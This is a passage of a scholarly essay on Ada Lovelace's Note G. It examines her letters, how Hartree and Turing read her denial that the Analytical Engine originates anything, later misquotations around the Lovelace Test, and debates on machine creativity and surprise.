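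### The private papers

Lovelace wrote most fully about discovery in an essay of 5 January 1841, two and a half years before the Notes. She called imagination "the Discovering Faculty, pre-eminently". She wrote that it "feels & discovers" a reality that the senses do not reach, and that mathematics is "the language of unseen relations between things". Today in Science History's *Countess of Lovelace Augusta Ada King Quotes* prints extracts from the essay, taken from Dorothy Stein's biography.

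Lovelace did not mention imagination when she wrote in Note G that the engine has "no power of anticipating any analytical relations or truths". The essay suggests a possible reason for that claim, which is that imagination discovers the unseen relations and a machine has no imagination. She may well have believed this, and the essay makes it more plausible that she thought of mathematical discovery as more than calculation. But the vocabulary the texts share proves little. She wrote in the essay that imagination feels and discovers, but in the footnote to Menabrea she also described the engine as feeling about in order to discover something, by which she meant a subtraction.

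The dates of the letters are also a problem. In the preface to *Ada: A Life and a Legacy* (1985), Stein warned that recipients or their heirs sometimes dated letters years later, and that even first-hand sources are unreliable when used alone. Both problems could affect the case for reading Note G through Lovelace's private papers. In one letter to her mother, Lovelace claimed a combination of qualities that made her "pre-eminently a discoverer of the hidden realities of nature". *Reading Note G* dates it to 30 July 1843, when she was finishing the Notes. Wolfram and Today in Science History both give 6 February 1841, and Wolfram fits the letter into the events of that winter, so the earlier date is more likely. Today in Science History also gives the 1841 date for the letter about the Bernoulli numbers. That must be wrong, because Lovelace mentions "one of my Notes" in it, and Menabrea did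 not publish the memoir she was annotating until October 1842.

Of Lovelace's letters, one from 1844 seems the hardest to reconcile with her denial that the engine can originate anything. She told her lawyer, the son of the science writer Mary Somerville, that she saw no reason why "cerebral matter" should be harder for mathematicians to manage than the matter of stars and planets. She hoped to leave to later generations "a Calculus of the Nervous System", as Wolfram quotes her. Together, the letter and the Notes suggest an argument that, because the brain obeys mathematical laws and the engine can follow any laws we know, an engine with the right cards could do whatever a brain does, including originate.

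Lovelace never drew that conclusion, and her comparison with astronomy does not imply it. An astronomer can calculate the path of Mars without making a planet, and a calculus of the nervous system might likewise describe a brain without thinking. She also wrote the letter more than a year after Note G, when her interests had turned to physiology, so it cannot show what she had in mind in July 1843. But the letter shows that she expected mathematics to cover the brain, so unless she had changed her mind since Note G, she probably did not base her remarks about the engine on a belief that minds lie outside natural law.

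That same autumn she told her mother that she was "simply the instrument for the divine purposes" and would only speak the voice that inspired her. *Reading Note G* connects this with a Romantic idea of the poet as a passive receiver, and compares the state she described with the states that cards put the engine into. If she thought she originated nothing herself, saying that a machine couldn't either would be no great slight. The comparison is interesting, but the evidence for it is poor. She was ill by then, and Stein regards the religious exaltation in her papers as a symptom of her condition. In 1841 she had boasted to her mother of her own powers of discovery, so her letters can support a view of her as either a discoverer or an instrument.

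Her comments on the Notes themselves are more useful. Around the time of publication, she wrote to her mother that she did not want people to have an "exaggerated and overrated" idea of their importance, almost the same words she had used about the engine at the start of Note G. Wolfram quotes this letter and another, in which she described her publication as having an undercurrent of "large, general, & metaphysical views" that were "rather hinted at & suggested than definitely expressed". This gives some support to readers who look for a philosophy behind the passage, but she did not say what the views were.

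## How later readers have understood her

Lovelace's Notes had few readers in the century after she wrote them. Babbage's son reprinted them in 1889, and sixty years later, as Rice recounts in *An Enchantress of Number*, the Cambridge physicist Douglas Hartree came across the reprint. Hartree quoted the passage in *Calculating Instruments and Machines* (1949). The next year the mathematician Alan Turing, who had worked out the theory of a general-purpose computer in 1936, discussed the passage in a paper on whether machines can think. Much of the later disagreement about what Lovelace meant goes back to how these two men used her words.

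### Hartree and the "electronic brain"

Hartree held his opinion before he read Lovelace. In November 1946 he wrote to *The Times* to object to the phrase "electronic brain", which newspapers were using for calculating machines and even for automatic pilots. He thought the phrase would make people believe that such a machine could "think for itself". In his view the designer and the operator had to do all the thinking beforehand, and the machine then followed their instructions exactly, even when these involved "judgment". He repeated the argument in his book and added that he had "found afterwards" that Lovelace had made the same point a century earlier.

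In *Can machines think?*, Bernardo Gonçalves shows that Hartree was arguing with Turing. In the month of the letter, *The Daily Telegraph* interviewed both men about the computer Turing was designing for the National Physical Laboratory. Turing expected that within about thirty years people would ask the machine questions as readily as they asked each other. Hartree said that the operator would always have to do a lot of thinking, and that the fashion for decrying human reason led "straight to Nazism". In *Lady Lovelace's Objection*, Gonçalves concludes that Hartree used her Notes to play down the idea that computers might match people in distinctively human abilities.

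Hartree was looking for support, so he is not the safest guide to Lovelace's meaning, but he understood the mechanical side well. His remark about judgment agrees with Babbage's answer to Mossotti, in which the person preparing the cards provides for every course in advance. He departed from Lovelace by making thinking the subject. In the passage, she wrote about originating things and anticipating truths of analysis, not thinking.

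### A judgement on the evidence of 1843

Hartree did not believe that Lovelace had settled the matter for all machines. He wrote that it might be possible to build electronic equipment that would think for itself, or that could learn through something like a conditioned reflex. But "the machines constructed or projected at the time" did not seem able to do this.

Turing (1950) quoted these remarks and said he was "in thorough agreement". He took Hartree to mean that "the evidence available to Lady Lovelace did not encourage her to believe" that the machines in question could think for themselves. But Hartree had just been describing his protest of 1946, and his phrase "at the time" probably refers to the computers of the 1940s, as Gonçalves reads it. On that reading, Hartree was answering a lecture of February 1947, in which Turing had called for "a machine that can learn from experience".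 So the idea that Lovelace was judging on the evidence of 1843 seems to come from Turing, although he credited it to Hartree.

Gonçalves (2024), in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, writes that Turing noted Hartree's anachronism in taking Lovelace's words out of their time and place. That goes a little too far, because in print Turing only agreed with Hartree, though he may have noticed an anachronism.

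Turing then argued that the Analytical Engine might have had the power that Lovelace denied it. The engine was a universal computer, which means that with enough storage and speed, and the right cards, it could imitate any other digital machine. So if some digital machine can think for itself, the engine could imitate that machine. Turing supposed that this argument had not occurred to Lovelace or Babbage, and added that they were under no obligation "to claim all that could be claimed".

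Much in the passage fits his interpretation. Lovelace wrote about one particular engine, said it had no pretensions to originate anything, and admitted that only experience with a finished engine would satisfy everyone. But the firmness of her denial is harder to reconcile with his reading. She raised the question of whether the engine could follow analysis in its whole extent, but expressed no doubt that it could not originate anything. If she had merely been reporting a lack of evidence, she would have hedged there too. More likely she was reasoning from the design, in which cards prepared by people determined whatever the engine did.

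### No machine could originate anything

Turing answered nine objections in his paper and named one of them "Lady Lovelace's objection". Under that heading he also answered two broader statements, that a machine can "never do anything really new" and that it can never "take us by surprise". He called these variants, so he was not claiming that she had made them. Later in the paper, however, he wrote that her objection "stated that the machine can only do what we tell it to do", adding the word "only" himself.

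Popular accounts attribute much more to her. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Turing Test of Computer Intelligence Is Too Easy*, Lovelace wrote in 1843 that computers cannot count as intelligent until they create something original that nobody programmed them to create. Vice credits her with nearly the same argument. She made no such argument, and the passage sets no condition for intelligence.

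Both articles are about the Lovelace Test, and the idea may have come from its inventors. Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci (2001), in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, wrote that Lovelace believed "only when computers originate things should they be believed to have minds". In a book chapter, Bringsjord and Ferrucci also gave what they called a charitable paraphrase of her argument. It begins "Computers can't create anything", on the grounds that creating requires originating, while computers merely do what people order them to do through programs. A survey, *Creativity in AI* (2024), prints a version of this paraphrase above Lovelace's name, as if she had written it. The survey also attributes to Turing the claim that machines can never take us by surprise, which he was trying to refute.

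The case for attributing the universal claim to Lovelace is stronger than these misquotations suggest, and it uses Turing's point about universality. If the Analytical Engine can imitate every digital computer, and if it cannot originate anything whatever cards it is given, then no digital computer can originate anything. But Lovelace had no theory of universal machines that would let her generalise from one engine to all of them, and she did not consider cards of a kind that nobody yet knew how to write. When she mentioned a thinking machine in Note A, she did not call it impossible. In *The Argument*, the introduction to a serialised history of computing, Bell fairly writes that she was describing Babbage's machine and opened the wider argument "without intending to".

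Some writers defend the universal claim as their own view. Robert Marks, in a book extract on Mind Matters (2022), argues that if creativity is properly defined, AI is "no more creative than a pencil". He cites Lovelace in support, but has to insert "[only]" into her sentence about what the engine can do.

Besides proposing a test, Bringsjord and his colleagues criticized Turing's reply about surprise, which they found "mysterious" at best and "incompetent" at worst, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*. They argued that computers do things their makers did not intend because the makers were careless or not clever enough, or because the hardware failed, and that none of this amounts to originating anything. *The Turing Test* answers that people originate something almost every time they hold a conversation, since they produce new sentences that suit the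 circumstances, and that computers might do so too. Chatbots now do, but this is a weaker sense of "originate" than Lovelace's. A new sentence that follows the rules of English is like a new Bernoulli number that follows from her equation, and she evidently did not think that the engine would originate the number.

*The Lovelace Test of Intelligence* (2025) sets out three conditions for the Lovelace Test: the machine must produce an output, it must be able to repeat the process that produced it, and its designer must be unable to explain how it did so. Requiring repetition rules out flukes. The third condition has some basis in what Lovelace wrote, because a designer who cannot explain an output can hardly have known how to order it. But the designer's ignorance doesn't show that the machine is the source of the result. In 2014, the AI researcher Mark Riedl proposed a revised test in which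 the machine must make a work of a given type that meets a human judge's criteria. This measures how well a machine does what a person orders, the ability Lovelace was most ready to grant.

AI systems produced new mathematical proofs in 2026. In *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson (October 2026) reports one that OpenAI released on 6 October, with a formal version for the proof checker Lean. It proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. He also reports the opinion of Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, that the proof introduces a completely new construction. This counts against the claim that no machine can originate anything, but it does not show whether Lovelace believed that claim.

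### What people know how to order

If Turing was right about universality, people could make the Analytical Engine think without rebuilding it, once they found out what to put on the cards. This draws attention to the words "know how to order it", which some readers take as the centre of the passage. On their view, Lovelace meant that the engine can carry out any procedure people can specify, but nothing else.

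In his 1947 lecture, before he is known to have discussed Lovelace, Turing had agreed that computers carried out only the processes people instructed them to. He said people had so far given them jobs "thought out in detail", whose principles the user fully understood, and asked whether people always had to use computers that way.

The philosopher Margaret Boden, in *The Creative Mind* (1990), thought Lovelace's remark correct and important if it means that a computer can do only what its program enables it to do, but much too hasty as an argument that computers have nothing to do with creativity. She argued that people who use it this way fail to distinguish four questions. Can ideas from computing help to explain human creativity? Can a computer do things that at least appear creative? Can it appear to recognise creativity? Can it really be creative, so that the credit does not all go to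 the programmer?

Lovelace's text addresses some of these questions much more directly than others. She did not discuss how human creativity works in the Notes. Her suggestion about music implies that the engine's results might well appear creative. Menabrea's example of π suggests that the engine could not recognise an important result when it had one, and so does her remark about anticipating truths. Her denial that the engine originates anything bears most directly on whether a machine can deserve credit for its results, and her answer for the Analytical Engine is plainly no.

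Boden also distinguished exploratory creativity, which works within an existing set of ideas, from transformational creativity, which changes the set. *Seeking the Unfamiliar but Memorable* (2026), a paper on machine creativity, gives this distinction shortly after quoting Lovelace. The terms are modern but fit the Notes quite well. An engine with the rules of harmony on its cards could explore the music those rules allow, but a person would have to change the rules. *Defining Computer Art* (2020) makes a similar division, in which Lovelace lets the engine arrange music but not originate it. She went further than that, writing that the engine might "compose".

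It is hard to say what counts as ordering a machine to do something. Rice twice told ChatGPT to write a limerick about Lovelace, wrote one himself, and judged all three equally terrible. He concluded that the software had failed the Lovelace Test because it "only did exactly what it was instructed to do". By that standard, a poet who writes a commissioned poem originates nothing either. For Lovelace and Menabrea, an order was a full set of steps on cards, but Rice gave ChatGPT no steps.

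Turing's learning machines raise the same difficulty. He proposed writing a program that would simulate a child's mind and then educating it, partly through rewards, which would make the machine more likely to repeat what it had just done, and punishments, which would make it less likely to. He taught one such machine a few things, but considered his teaching method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success. The programmer specifies how such a machine learns but not what it will learn to do. Lovelace's sentence is still true of the machine, since people know how to order it to learn, but a reader can no longer infer much from the sentence about how the machine will behave. The Notes don't describe an engine that rewrites its own cards in the light of experience, so they don't show what she would have said about one.

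### Consequences and surprise

Lovelace wrote that the engine helps in "making available what we are already acquainted with". Some readers see in this a more general claim, that deduction only makes explicit what people already know. A reasonable argument for that view is that anyone who accepts certain premises has in some sense already accepted the conclusions that follow from them, so a machine that derives those conclusions has added nothing.

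Turing thought that people who denied that machines could surprise anyone were making a mistake of this kind. They assumed that when a mind meets a fact, all its consequences "spring into the mind simultaneously with it", and so they saw no virtue in "the mere working out of consequences". Elsewhere in the paper he described a small program he had set up on the Manchester computer. Given one sixteen-figure number, the machine returned another within two seconds, and he defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the next. Turing knew the rule, but he would still have had to work through it to find the answers.

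This does not answer Lovelace, because her Bernoulli example and the invented series in Note F show that she did not think knowing a law meant knowing all its results.

She and Turing did differ over who should get the credit. Delacroix (2021), in *Computing Machinery, Surprise and Originality*, quotes a 1951 BBC broadcast in which Turing considered a program that leads a machine to do something interesting "which we had not anticipated". He was inclined to say that the machine had originated something, rather than that "the originality lies entirely with us". Lovelace's invented series would come close to meeting his condition, yet she credited people with the laws and claimed no credit for the engine. The two could have agreed about everything the engine did and still disagreed about whether to call it origination.

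Delacroix objects that Turing replaced originality with surprise, a concept that never appears in the Notes. An artist may do something new that surprises nobody, and a person who follows instructions exactly may surprise many people. Turing's own examples were slight, such as assuming that two voltages were equal, forgetting the assumption, and being surprised by the experiment. The objection is sound as an account of Lovelace's meaning, because she was concerned with where results come from, while surprise depends on who is watching. *Seeking the Unfamiliar but Memorable* repeats Turing's substitution by quoting her and then defining creativity by its "effect on an observer".

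But another of Turing's replies does concern sources. He asked who could be sure that his own original work was not "the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching". If being the source of something means owing nothing to earlier instruction, few people originate anything. Lovelace did not need to face this problem, because she was only comparing the engine with the people who would prepare its cards, and those people clearly supplied the laws.

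### Ambivalence and the risk of materialism

Green doubts that the Notes express one settled view and finds it "hard to know exactly what opinion to attribute to her". He writes that the passage seems to rule out any belief that the engine could think, but that elsewhere Lovelace called the engine "a uniting link" between matter and mental processes and described it as "feeling about" to discover something.

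He also suggests why someone in Babbage's circle might have avoided speaking plainly. A machine that thought would have encouraged materialism, the doctrine that the mind is only matter at work, and professing it in early Victorian England was likely to ruin a career. John Elliotson, a well-known mesmerist, failed to avoid such dangers and resigned from University College in 1838. The physiologist William Benjamin Carpenter, who briefly tutored Lovelace's children, had to avoid similar trouble while he built his career.

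Green offers this mainly to explain Babbage's caution, but he warns against supposing that Babbage secretly believed the engine could think. Babbage seems to have been sincerely religious. He wrote a book in reply to William Whewell, who had argued that the deductive sciences, including mathematics, reveal nothing of the divine. Babbage's friend Buxton, who wrote his biography at his direction, quoted Thomas Hobbes at length on reasoning as a kind of calculation, but admitted that Babbage had left no record of his own views on the subject.

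The explanation fits Lovelace less well. She had no scientific post to lose, although as a countess she had a reputation to consider. If she had feared sounding like a materialist, she could easily have left out the uniting link.

Much of the tension also disappears when we look closely at what she was describing. The engine "feels" by performing a subtraction. Her larger claims for it probably owe more to algebra than to any theory of the mind. Green himself notes that De Morgan and others were arguing that algebraic symbols need not stand for quantities. In the law a + b = b + a, the plus sign could mean "tied to", because if a is tied to b, then b is tied to a. A machine that handled such symbols could work on many things besides numbers. Green reads her suggestion about music this way, and says that people mistake it for a claim that the engine would be intelligent enough to compose.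 The "uniting link" can be read similarly, since Lovelace was writing about machinery that combines general symbols. Only the ambiguous sentence in Note A about a thinking or reasoning machine remains to be explained.
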